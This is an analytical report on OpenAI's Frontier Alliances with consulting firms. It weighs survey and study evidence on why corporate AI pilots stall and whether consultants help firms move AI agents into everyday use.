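A consultancy that charges by the hour earns half as much if it finishes in half the time. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, explain why clients have accepted such contracts. Clients can't fully see how hard their consultants work, and often can't tell what the work achieved, so they pay for something they can count, such as hours. Contract theory, the branch of economics Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos use, recommends basing the fee on whichever measure is the better guide to the consultants' effort:

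weight on results ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the cost measure ÷ noise in the results measure

Inputs here are hours and other costs, and noise is the variance in each measure that is unrelated to effort. If the cost measure is four times as noisy as the results measure, the fee should give results four times as much weight as costs. If both measures are very noisy, neither is much use, and the client does better to pay a fixed retainer.

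AI makes a consulting firm's costs harder for the client to measure accurately. Consultants with AI tools may finish in an afternoon an analysis that used to take a week, but the client sees only the finished work, which makes it easier for the firm to pad its bill. Results become easier to measure when AI agents run in the client's own systems, because the agents keep a record of how well they perform.

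But a record of performance does not show who deserves the credit. If an online shop installs a complaints agent and changes its payment provider in the same month, its logs may show fewer complaints but not how much the consultants contributed. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect many clients to keep paying permanently for a mix of work and results. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate the clients' disadvantage, since they were writing for consulting executives and Accenture has given money to Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford.

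Greg Meyers, chief digital and technology officer of the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, said in August that consulting firms usually reward their partners for selling more to the same client every year, at higher prices. His company objects to this. It has pressed its advisers to cut their costs or to accept fixed prices or fees linked to performance, and has asked some firms to change the team on its account. If the results disappoint, he said, the company can bring the work in-house more easily than ever. Meyers was talking about technology consultants in general, not the Frontier Alliances. His objection is mainly to how firms charge and reward their partners, and it would be much weaker if the four firms charged for working agents. The firms did not mention fees in their February announcements.

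Other critics doubt that the firms have the right people. Edward Sharpless wrote on the Sharpless AI website that companies that pay premium rates for AI expertise get "generalists with fresh certifications who are learning on their client's dime". As an AI adviser, Sharpless competes with the big firms. But certification was one of the few concrete commitments in the alliances, and a certificate doesn't show that someone has built an agent that works.

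In a speech in May, Phil Fersht, who heads the analyst firm HFS Research, contrasted consultants with forward-deployed engineers (HFS Research, *Events NY Spring Summit 2026 Day 1 Transcript*, 2026). Consultants "optimize organizational theory", he said, while these engineers make things work despite bad data, old workflows and legal constraints. He described the engineer as a business analyst, a software engineer and a relationship specialist in one person. A client that hires a strategy consultancy and an integrator may need three people for the same job, and information can be lost at each handover between them. The alliances were supposed to reduce this risk by placing OpenAI's engineers beside the consultants.

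The day after the announcement, the analyst firm Constellation Research applied the complaint about cost to these deals. Its *New tech, same enterprise playbook* (2026) mocked AI companies for copying the sales model of the software companies they were expected to overthrow, a model that has "gobbled up your budget for years". But the firm conceded that agents need knowledge of a company's processes and connections to its systems, and that there is no "easy button". Clients may therefore be unable to avoid the extra cost of consultants.

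Some clients would rather deal directly with the supplier. Nicholas Jotischky of the market research group Source Global described their attitude as "why can't I just go straight to a technology firm", according to The Irish Times. He was talking about the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, PwC and KPMG), none of which belongs to the Frontier Alliances, but a company interested in Frontier could ask the same question. Mark Barrocas, chief executive of the appliance maker SharkNinja, said his managers got better results working directly with technology companies than with a consultant who "doesn't necessarily know the business".

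The analyst firm Forrester was puzzled by the alliances. Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy* called them a "vaguely defined, but cool sounding arrangement", though it agreed that OpenAI needs such partners to reach more companies. Forrester reported that IBM, by contrast, would commit to a sales number in its own partnership with OpenAI.

In its advice about IBM, Forrester also suggested a way to test whether a consultancy brings a client closer to OpenAI or only acts as an intermediary. The client would ask the consultancy for an improvement to OpenAI's product and see whether it soon appears in OpenAI's plans. The test suits the four firms just as well, since OpenAI promised them access to its product teams. Forrester also advised clients to be wary of buying OpenAI's technology through IBM's contract, and to expect a direct relationship with both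 companies.

Another difficulty, which Kahn raised, is that the four firms also do a lot of work with Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow, whose products Frontier could displace. A consultant who recommends Frontier to a chief executive may therefore annoy a software company that brings their firm much of its business.

### The case that the product decides

Some of the most successful software of the past few years reached companies through their employees. Forrester argued that people who use ChatGPT at home are likely to use it at work too, and that their employers respond by considering a company-wide contract. OpenAI gained a great deal this way at first, but fell behind because Anthropic "did it better" with Claude Code and with Cowork, a similar tool for office work. So many programmers adopted Claude Code that businesses came to spend more with Anthropic than with OpenAI, according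 to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *OpenAI-Anthropic enterprise rivalry heats up* (2026). If this explains Anthropic's lead, OpenAI should be able to recover by making Codex better than Claude Code, whether or not it sells through consultants.

OpenAI partly agrees that such tools spread by themselves. Dresser wrote in April that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and that companies could introduce it more easily because employees "already know how to work with it". She also reported that use of OpenAI's agentic tools, such as Codex, had grown more than fivefold since the start of the year. Yet that same month, according to Axios, OpenAI was enlisting consulting partners to help companies deploy Codex. Dresser told Axios that the partners would help companies "rethink their business processes".

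Fersht explained why someone may adopt AI in a day at home but wait months for it at work. At home nobody asks for a business case, and users put up with mistakes because the tool saves them time. At work the data sits in separate systems, security rules forbid personal accounts, and nobody knows who is liable if something goes wrong. The best employees already use AI, he said, while their companies are "still forming committees". His account supports both sides, since employees saw what AI was good for without an adviser, but consultants offer to remove the obstacles they meet at work.

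The example of Claude Code is strong evidence about tools for individuals but weaker evidence about the agents that Frontier was built to run. A programmer can try a coding assistant on her own code, run the tests, and discard the result if it fails. An agent that issues refunds spends the company's money and changes records that other departments rely on, so no employee can properly adopt it alone.

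Others who focus on the product disagree with OpenAI about what is wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants* said that agents "often don't work reliably out of the box" and gave the example of a retailer whose support agents kept mixing up serial numbers. Redesigning a department would not fix that, but a better model or careful engineering might.

Suppliers can also design their products so that clients need fewer consultants. The German software company SAP says planned changes to its systems will cut clients' spending on outside consultants by up to 50%. Its chief financial officer, Dominik Asam, expects AI to "massively displace" parts of consulting.

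When the Financial Times asked Ezzat about SAP's figure, he laughed and said, "We don't see 50 per cent," though he agreed that Capgemini now installs SAP's software faster and at lower cost. He considers falling prices normal in his business, and said Capgemini would need three or four times as many people if it still worked as it did 20 years ago. His argument depends on clients finding new work for consultants as the old work gets cheaper. Jacob Thaysen, a former management consultant who runs the gene-sequencing company Illumina, thinks the new work will lie mainly in "advising leaders", which would favour McKinsey and BCG over the integrators. But several executives told the Financial Times that ChatGPT or Claude can already write a market research report almost as good as one from McKinsey or BCG.

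### Four questions of fact

Most of this disagreement comes down to four questions, the most basic of which is what keeps companies from putting agents into everyday use. If agents fail mainly because they are unreliable, OpenAI has misdescribed the problem, and better models will help more than better organisation. If the obstacles are organisational, consultants may still be unable to remove them. A separate question is therefore whether companies that hire consultants get more agents into everyday use than companies that do not.

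Even good consultants may recommend another supplier if they earn more by doing so, and OpenAI may take over the consulting work itself. Whether these conflicts of interest exist depends on what each company has sold and built since February. The alliances could also succeed for clients without helping OpenAI gain on Anthropic, because Anthropic has the same partners, as Constellation Research pointed out.

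## What keeps companies from moving beyond AI pilots?

OpenAI justified the Frontier Alliances on the premise that companies' organisation, rather than the models' ability, limits what they get from AI. Surveys up to December 2026 leave little doubt that most companies use AI lightly and have gained little from it. But few of the surveys cover the reasons, and their results could look much the same whether managers were slow or the AI made too many mistakes.

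### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known number in this debate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The report claimed that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, and news outlets turned this into the claim that 95% of pilots fail.

MIT NANDA's own figures support neither version. They cover custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into normal use. As Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2026, this means 80% had not run a pilot, so they can't be counted as pilot failures. Of those that had, a quarter (5 ÷ 20) put the tool into normal use. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about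 83% of pilots led to use.

The standard for success was also high. Users or executives had to credit the tool with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a project that broke even counted as a failure. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, quotes their warning that six months may be too short for complex systems. MIT NANDA found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so many of their projects would have failed the test simply because they were unfinished. Kevin Werbach, whose critique appears in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), read the report several times without finding where the 95% came from, and noted that "unsuccessful" under this definition does not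 mean zero return.

Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) gave the sample as 150 executives and 350 employees. Wiblin found only 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report itself. Five per cent of 52 is two or three organisations. If three pilots out of about ten succeeded, the true success rate could be between about 7% and 65% because of sampling error alone.

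MIT NANDA also reported that projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house. Consultants could cite this in their favour, but the partners were mainly suppliers that sold an AI tool and adapted it to the customer. Some of the savings at successful companies also came from replacing "expensive consultants" with AI. MIT NANDA cautioned that companies that buy from outside may differ in skill or willingness to take risks, which could explain the gap. The two percentages are also hard to reconcile with the 25% success rate, because any average of them would fall between 33% and 67%. For these figures, MIT NANDA must have counted something different or used a looser definition of success.

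According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on AI agents, one at Microsoft and another at a startup. They concluded that existing tools fail because they do not learn, and recommended agent technology, including NANDA's own. The report is therefore weak evidence for any particular failure rate, but its interviews still show what users complained about.

### What larger surveys found

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian companies between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with three central banks and an Australian university, with funding from a British research council, a foundation and a Stanford programme. None of these partners or funders sells AI or advice on installing it.

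In the survey, 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. That figure includes companies that did not use AI, 31% of the total. But even if every company that reported an effect was a user, only about 16% of users had noticed one (11 ÷ 69). Yotzov and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.29% over three years, counting a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The survey ended just before OpenAI launched Frontier, so it mostly measures the effect of chatbots and older kinds of AI.

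In November 2026 the Bank of England reported that companies put AI's contribution to productivity at around 0.5% over three years (Heaton, 2026, *Half a per cent in three years*). The figure was below 0.3% when the same panel of executives supplied the British answers for Yotzov and colleagues, so the gain may have nearly doubled in less than a year, unless the two calculations differ. In the United States, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*) also found small effects, and they attribute the recent rise in American productivity to causes older than generative AI.

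Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain they had seen so far. The same panels have predicted their own sales and staffing well, but their AI forecasts may be less reliable, since managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity, according to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026).

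Survey estimates of how many companies use AI at all vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked similar questions in June 2026. McKinsey runs its own survey, which Yotzov and colleagues cite.

| Survey | Respondents | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, 2025–26 | About 117,000 businesses; 10% response rate | 18% |
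| ONS, June 2026 | 38,637 businesses; 27% response rate | 35% of those with 10 or more employees |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2025–26 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 69% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | 1,993 people in 105 countries | 88% |

Much of the difference comes from what the surveys ask. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and 10% of businesses said yes in September. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, showed that the share rose to 17.3% in November, when the bureau asked about AI use in any business function. Surveys that list specific technologies also tend to report higher AI use, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives such a list, which included robots and self-driving vehicles.

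The official surveys show that use is shallow. Among American businesses that use AI, 57% apply it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. In Britain, only 10% of users told the ONS that they used it extensively. Economists described the pattern to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

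In McKinsey's survey, 61% of respondents reported that AI had no effect on their company's earnings, a smaller share than the 89% who saw no effect on productivity in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. The two questions differ, and McKinsey's respondents probably work at larger companies, but the comparison shows no sign that McKinsey exaggerates how badly AI is going, even though it sells help with AI and might benefit from doing so.

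Reliable figures are scarcer for pilots themselves, which the official surveys do not count. Fortune cited a Capgemini finding that 88% of AI pilots had failed to reach normal use in 2023, and an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots by 2025. MIT NANDA's figures imply a failure rate of 75%. The three rates use different definitions of failure, and two of the three sources had a commercial interest in the subject.

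### Evidence that organisation is the limit

Every company can buy roughly the same models, so differences in AI use between companies in the same industry must have some other cause. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying British companies were more likely to use AI, even after allowing for industry. So were companies with younger directors. A director's age may well affect whether the company tries a model.

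The ONS also found that companies with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI. In its earlier research, the most common obstacles were difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and a lack of expertise. In the EU, about 71% of companies that considered AI but decided against it in 2024 blamed a lack of expertise, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, which uses official EU statistics.

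Executives in the United States also told Peck (2026, *AI's anti-change agents*) that their companies had spent heavily on AI tools for employees, and that most had not worked out what to do next. The fastest mid-sized companies in MIT NANDA's study went from a pilot to full use in about 90 days, a third of the time large companies needed. The large companies had more money and staff for the work, so their slowness is probably partly due to how they are run.

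These answers are open to interpretation. A company that lacks the expertise to use AI might need training or AI that takes less expertise. In June 2026, 41% of British businesses with ten or more employees reported no obstacles, but few of them are likely to have been using AI extensively. The North Carolina Department of Commerce reported that about 63% of the state's businesses with no plans for AI called it "not applicable". Some of those businesses will be right, but others will have overlooked a use for it.

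Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the broadest version of the organisational argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients will not get new drugs much sooner unless testing also gets faster.

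The electrification of American factories offers some support for this. Factories drew 9% of their power from electricity in 1909 and 53% in 1929, according to figures Goldschlag collected. Electric motors improved over those twenty years, but factory owners also had to rebuild plants designed around steam engines.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their essay to announce a research organisation that will study such bottlenecks. It presents a position and a research plan, not measurements from companies. Many of the obstacles it describes, such as the rules for clinical trials, are also outside any consultancy's control. The essay's argument would support OpenAI's premise about where the limit lies, but it gives no particular reason to hire McKinsey or Accenture.

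### Evidence that the models are a limit too

Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the best-known advocates of the organisational argument, also think that models still fall short on a large class of work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with an easily checked answer and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A lot of company work is open-ended too. It is easy to check whether an agent refunded the right amount, but much harder to check whether it treated an angry customer fairly.

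MIT NANDA interviewed people in 52 organisations and asked how often they ran into various obstacles. The most frequent was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concern about model quality. Executives also often blamed the models' performance, according to the original Fortune story, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. MIT NANDA set these complaints aside because the same people were happy to use ChatGPT on their own.

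One of its own cases shows why that conclusion was hasty. A law firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but one of its lawyers preferred ChatGPT for drafting, even though the supplier said its tool used the same underlying technology. The fault was in the product built around the model. But the lawyer did not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Reorganising the firm would not have solved either problem, though better software might have. Frontier's memory for past tasks is an attempt to provide it.

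*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an older example from medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor already suspected an infection. The tool was a statistical predictor, not an AI agent, but changing how a hospital was managed would not have made its warnings arrive earlier.

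Programming is the clearest case of AI use spreading quickly once the tools were good enough. MIT NANDA listed code generation among the successful kinds of AI pilot in 2025, and within a year programmers' enthusiasm for Claude Code had helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in business spending. There is little sign that employers had to redesign their engineering departments first, which suggests that the way a company is organised does not always limit adoption.

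Programming may have moved beyond pilots first partly because software departments had already done the organisational work. They had ways to catch and undo an AI's mistakes, such as automatic tests, review by colleagues and a record of every change. Few complaints departments check refunds as thoroughly.

### Why the two explanations overlap

A more reliable model needs less organisation around it. Suppose an online shop's AI agent takes five steps to settle a complaint and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent of each other, it settles 0.95⁵, or 77%, of complaints correctly. Suppose also that an employee needs ten minutes to settle a complaint herself, four minutes to check the agent's work, and ten minutes to redo a case the agent got wrong. The staff time per complaint is then:

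minutes per complaint = share of cases checked × (4 + share of cases wrong × 10)

| Each step right | Wrong cases per 1,000 | Minutes if staff check every case | Minutes if staff check one in ten | Errors that reach customers if staff check one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 226 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 204 |
| 99% | 49 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 44 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4 |

With the weakest model, the shop has to check every case and saves less than four of the original ten minutes. Switching to the best model while still checking everything saves only about two more. The shop saves much more time when it stops checking most cases, but it can risk that only with a reliable model. Someone at the shop has to make that decision and take responsibility for the four errors that still reach customers. A manager who sees the modest savings in the first column of minutes could reasonably blame the model,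 while a consultant could reasonably blame the manager for checking too much.

Better models can also reduce integration work. If a model recognises that two email addresses belong to one customer, the integrator doesn't have to clean up the records first, and a model that can operate ordinary software needs fewer custom connections. Integration work can also improve the results from the same model. Clear refund rules make it more accurate, and BBVA's credit tool improved when an engineer rearranged its agents, though it was still wrong a fifth of the time, a high error rate for a bank.

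OpenAI's premise is strongest for obstacles that even a perfect model would not remove, such as permissions, disputes over data and legal liability. It is weakest where employees spend their time correcting the AI's mistakes, because the next model may remove much of that work without a consultant's help.

### Data that would separate them

OpenAI could use its own customers to test its premise that the model isn't what holds pilots back. Companies on Frontier can replace an agent's model without changing its permissions, data or instructions. If many stalled pilots went into normal use soon after such an upgrade, while similar pilots on the old model stayed stuck, the model was the obstacle. If the upgrade made no difference, OpenAI would have much better evidence for its premise than it has published so far.

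A fuller experiment would also vary the organisation. A company with many similar branches could randomly give some the new model, some redesigned jobs and clearer rules, some both and some neither. If the branches with both changes gained more than the sum of the two separate gains, that would confirm that each change depends on the other, as in the complaints example.

Records of why pilots stopped would be easier to collect. For each one, a company could note whether the agent gave wrong answers, could not reach the data, cost too much, or had no manager willing to take responsibility for it. The consulting firms see many stopped pilots, but they have a reason to emphasise the problems they can fix, so an outsider would need to classify the causes.

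If official surveys asked about AI agents, they could help show what keeps companies from moving beyond pilots. The ONS says it is exploring ways to measure "agentic workflows". The obstacles it discusses in its current results include cost, regulation, employees' concerns and a lack of expertise, but not AI that makes too many mistakes.

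## Do consultants get AI into everyday use?

The Frontier Alliances can help clients only if consultants can remove whatever keeps AI out of everyday use. Good evidence that they can would be a client that put agents into everyday use with a consultancy's help, and some reason to think it would not have managed alone.

### Client projects of the four firms

In June 2026 Padraig McDonnell, chief executive of the American laboratory instrument maker Agilent, said that a collaboration with OpenAI and BCG was speeding up the use of AI across the business while Agilent developed more intelligent instruments, software and services. OpenAI published his statement in its announcement of the Partner Network. He did not name a tool that BCG had built or give a figure for any change. The unnamed life sciences company whose project BCG described in July may be Agilent, but BCG gave no results for that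 project either.

BCG and Accenture made broader claims to Haranas the same month, but neither named a client or gave a measurement. Sylvain Duranton of BCG said the two companies were helping clients "deliver measurable business impact", and Lan Guan of Accenture spoke of transformation "at speed and scale".

BCG's *Agents Accelerate Next Wave of AI Value Creation* (2025) gives figures for older work. It describes a shipbuilder whose agents run a design process across more than 14 systems and cut the design effort for a key component by 45%. It also describes a lender that approved mortgages 20% faster and freed half its mortgage assessors' capacity. BCG did not name these clients, so outsiders cannot check the numbers. The percentages presumably compare each client with its own past. If fewer people applied for mortgages that year, approvals would have sped up without any agents. Freed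 capacity saves the lender nothing until it gives the assessors other work or employs fewer of them.

Another client on BCG's list was a payroll provider that sped up its processing by more than 50%. In August 2026 Paychex, a large American payroll company, reported fewer payroll errors and more efficient service from its own WISE agents, based on more than 50,000 early adopters. The two results may be unrelated, since Paychex's *WISE at Work* (2026) came out a year after BCG's list. Paychex's results would count in favour of consultants only if there were evidence that BCG or another of the four firms worked on WISE. Paychex also measured the results itself, and early adopters may differ from customers who waited.

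OpenAI's own success stories aren't evidence for the consultants either. OpenAI reported that agents had given salespeople at an investment company over 90% more time with customers when it launched Frontier, 18 days before it announced the alliances. HP was expanding its use of Frontier in June (Abdullahi, 2026, *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations*), but its gains up to then came from OpenAI's models and ChatGPT.

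| Client | Outside help | What it used | Reported result | Source of the figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agilent | OpenAI and BCG | No specific tool named | None | None | Nothing |
| Unnamed lender | BCG, before the alliance | Agents for flagged mortgage applications | Approvals 20% faster | BCG | Probably its own past |
| Paychex | Not established | WISE agents | Fewer payroll errors | Paychex | Unclear |
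| HP | OpenAI | ChatGPT for security teams | 82 hours a week saved | OpenAI | An estimate |
| BBVA | An OpenAI engineer | Credit-risk tool | Accuracy up from under 60% to 80% | A BBVA manager | The bank's earlier version |

### The BBVA credit-risk tool

The BBVA case, reported by the Wall Street Journal on 31 July 2026 and retold by Zhao, is the most informative of these. After the bank's risk team spent months on its credit-risk tool, an OpenAI engineer helped rebuild it with agents that check other agents' output, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. Fran Martínez López, the bank's head of risk transformation, said OpenAI had shown his team how to build this kind of tool.

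Zhao does not describe the individual agents, but the principle is simple. One agent might read a company's accounts and draft an assessment, while a second compares each figure in the draft with the accounts and sends back any that don't match. Suppose the first agent is right in 60% of cases. The second finds half of the mistakes, the first then corrects them, and the second never objects to a correct answer. Accuracy becomes:

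60% + (40% × ½) = 80%

So a checker that misses half the mistakes could account for the whole gain, but only if it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. If both misread a table in the same way, the checker won't catch the error.

Before the engineer arrived, BBVA employees had already built more than 2,900 custom versions of ChatGPT in five months, according to OpenAI. One was for credit-risk analysts, though it may be unrelated to the later tool. The bank had the model, the data and willing staff, but apparently lacked someone who knew how to design a system of agents. One experienced engineer seems to have filled that gap, which supports Fersht's view that companies need people who build things and make them work.

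The evidence has several weaknesses, even as a case for engineers. The figures come from a bank that has invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, according to American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI*. Zhao does not define accuracy or give the number of test cases. OpenAI may have released a better model during the rebuild, which could have raised accuracy under the old design too. The bank's analysts also may not use the tool every day, even if it is more accurate.

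The case is very weak evidence for consultants, because Zhao mentions no consulting firm in it. The engineer came from the company that makes the model, and the problem was technical. BBVA's risk team seems not to have needed the organisational help or the access to senior people that consultants are said to offer. Vikas Taneja, who runs BCG's partnerships, described consultants' strength as solving organisational problems such as change management. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner argued that AI companies lack consultants' access to boards and senior executives, though OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards.

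A consultant with enough training might have suggested the same design, and OpenAI's plan to certify consultants depends on that being possible. But the alliances will make it harder to tell whose work led to an improvement, because OpenAI's engineers work alongside the consultants' teams, as Kahn reported. If BCG had been reorganising BBVA's risk department in the same months, both BCG and OpenAI could have claimed credit.

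### What research on consulting has found

Economists have better evidence on whether consulting works in general. For *What Does Consulting Do?* (2025), Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer used Belgian tax records of sales between companies from 2002 to 2023. The records show which companies paid the ten largest strategy consultancies, whether or not the project went well. This avoids the main problem with client stories, that the consultancy picks them.

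The economists studied 296 companies whose yearly spending on these consultancies jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times the average of the previous three years. They followed these clients from four years before the jump to four years after it. On average, the clients spent about €600,000 in the first year, or 3% of their wage bill. Fewer than 40% were still buying consulting a year later.

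Companies that hire consultants are larger and more productive than others, so a simple comparison would flatter the consultants. Bijnens and colleagues instead compared clients with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of companies that had never hired any of the ten consultancies. They chose the weights so that the mix had developed in parallel with the clients in the four years before the consultants came. The estimated effect is then:

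effect = change at the clients − change in the synthetic control

Value added per worker (a company's sales minus the goods and services it buys in) rose 3.6% more at the clients, averaged over the first five years. Average wages rose 2.7% more, and profitability barely changed. The standard error of the 3.6% figure is 1.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 7%. The productivity gain grew over time, even after most clients had stopped paying the consultants, which suggests that the companies had changed how they worked.

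Bijnens and colleagues warn that some of the gain may have come from changes the clients would have made anyway. A new chief executive who hires consultants, for example, may already have planned to restructure the company. The economists also chose not to calculate whether clients earned back what they spent on consultants.

Experiments can rule out this problem because the clients are chosen at random. In one, published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors provided consulting to textile plants in India. Productivity rose by 17%, nearly five times the Belgian figure, though the two studies measured productivity differently. A similar experiment with small and medium-sized companies in Mexico found a gain of about 27%. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that consultants in poorer countries can fix basic problems that a typical Belgian client solved long ago, but they call this explanation speculative.

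The large companies that OpenAI wants to reach resemble the Belgian clients more than the Indian plants, so a small gain is more likely. The gain may be even smaller for the largest companies, because productivity rose more at Belgian clients that had been small, unproductive or unprofitable, while the bigger clients' revenue was flat or fell slightly. The median Belgian client had about 90 full-time employees, so even most of the bigger ones were much smaller than HP or BBVA.

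The ten consultancies in the Belgian data probably include McKinsey and BCG, but the study covers strategy and management advice, so it has less bearing on the software integration that Accenture and Capgemini do. Neither the Belgian study nor the Indian experiment measured whether clients got AI agents into everyday use. MIT NANDA compared tools built with outside partners to tools built in-house, but most of those partners were software suppliers. The research makes it plausible that consultants can change how a company works, which is part of what the four firms promise.

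### Why success stories mislead

The successes a consultancy publishes show that its AI projects can reach everyday use, but not how often they do. Suppose a consultancy carries out 100 projects, 10 of which reach everyday use, and publishes only those 10. Its website would show only successes, though its true success rate is 10%. A better consultancy with 60 successes out of 100 might also publish only its best 10, and its website would look the same.

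The size of the published gains can mislead too. Suppose agents make no difference at any of 100 clients, but processing times change for other reasons. The average change is zero, and about two thirds of the clients end up within 12% of where they started. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the ten luckiest clients will improve by about 21% on average, close to the 20% BCG reported for its lender. BCG's agents may well have caused that improvement, but a reader who sees only the successes can't rule out luck.

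Selection also happens before a project begins. One expert told Bijnens and colleagues that consultancies prefer financially stable, high-performing clients that can "generate successful case studies". Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers, told the newsletter Engineering Leadership that they should work on problems whose solution is worth much more than the work itself. That is a sensible use of about 200 people, but it means that their results come from unusually promising problems. A consultant could do equally good work on an ordinary problem and get smaller results.

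Consultants may sincerely overrate their effect on clients. In the survey by Bijnens and colleagues, 79% of consultants agreed that consulting makes clients more productive and helps them grow, compared with 51% of academics. On average, the consultants also predicted larger revenue gains than the Belgian data showed.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would count every project from the day it starts, including those the client later abandons. Companies that want agents for similar work would all get Frontier, and a lottery would decide whether they install it with their own staff alone or with help from an OpenAI engineer, a consulting firm, or both. The most important comparison for judging the alliances would be between companies that had both and those that had only an engineer, because it would show what the consultants add. OpenAI has had more demand than it can meet,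 so some customers have to wait anyway, and it would lose little by choosing their order at random.

The main measure would be the share of projects in everyday use after a year. Counting again a year after the outsiders leave would test Dresser's expectation that clients become self-sufficient. An independent party would also need to record errors, staff time and the full cost, including the consultants' fees. The definitions have to be fixed before the work begins, which is not standard practice in consulting. Consultants surveyed by Bijnens and colleagues said that a notable share of projects have no formal measure of success.

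The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose a quarter of projects succeed without outside help, as MIT NANDA's figures for custom tools imply, and consultants raise that to 40%. Researchers would need about 150 companies with consultants and another 150 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of clients for one consulting firm, but OpenAI already had more than a million business customers when it launched Frontier.

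If OpenAI and the firms reject a lottery, they could compare the consultancies' clients with the companies those consultancies turn away. Consultancies rarely refuse work, and a conflict of interest is among the most common reasons they do. A bank that BCG refuses because it already advises a competitor may be just as capable as one it accepts, so the refused bank's progress is a reasonable guide to what the accepted bank would have achieved without BCG. Bijnens and colleagues considered this comparison for Belgium but could not get systematic records of refusals, though the four firms could look up their own.

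## Do OpenAI and the consulting firms compete with each other?

On 11 May 2026, eleven weeks after announcing the Frontier Alliances, OpenAI launched a services company that sells some of the same work as the four consulting firms. McKinsey and Capgemini invested in it. In June OpenAI opened a partner programme to the four firms' competitors as well. The firms have conflicting interests too, because they install business software that Frontier could displace.

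### The OpenAI Deployment Company

The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI majority-owns and controls, started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, according to OpenAI (2026). The private equity firm TPG led the investment. The company was valued at $10 billion before the investment, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026), so $4 billion would buy about 29% of it ($4 billion ÷ $14 billion).

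The Deployment Company got most of its first engineers by buying other firms. At the launch, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, an AI consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, whose clients included Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July, the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, a software company that has long placed its engineers with customers. With Northslope, it would have hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI also planned to lend the Deployment Company some of its engineers, Zhao reported.

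A typical engagement begins with a study of where AI would create the most value for the client. The client's managers and the engineers then pick a few workflows to start with, such as complaints and supplier invoices at an online shop. The engineers design, build and test a system for each workflow, connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls, and put the system into daily use. At the end of July, the Deployment Company was still selecting its first clients, giving priority to companies that had long worked with OpenAI.

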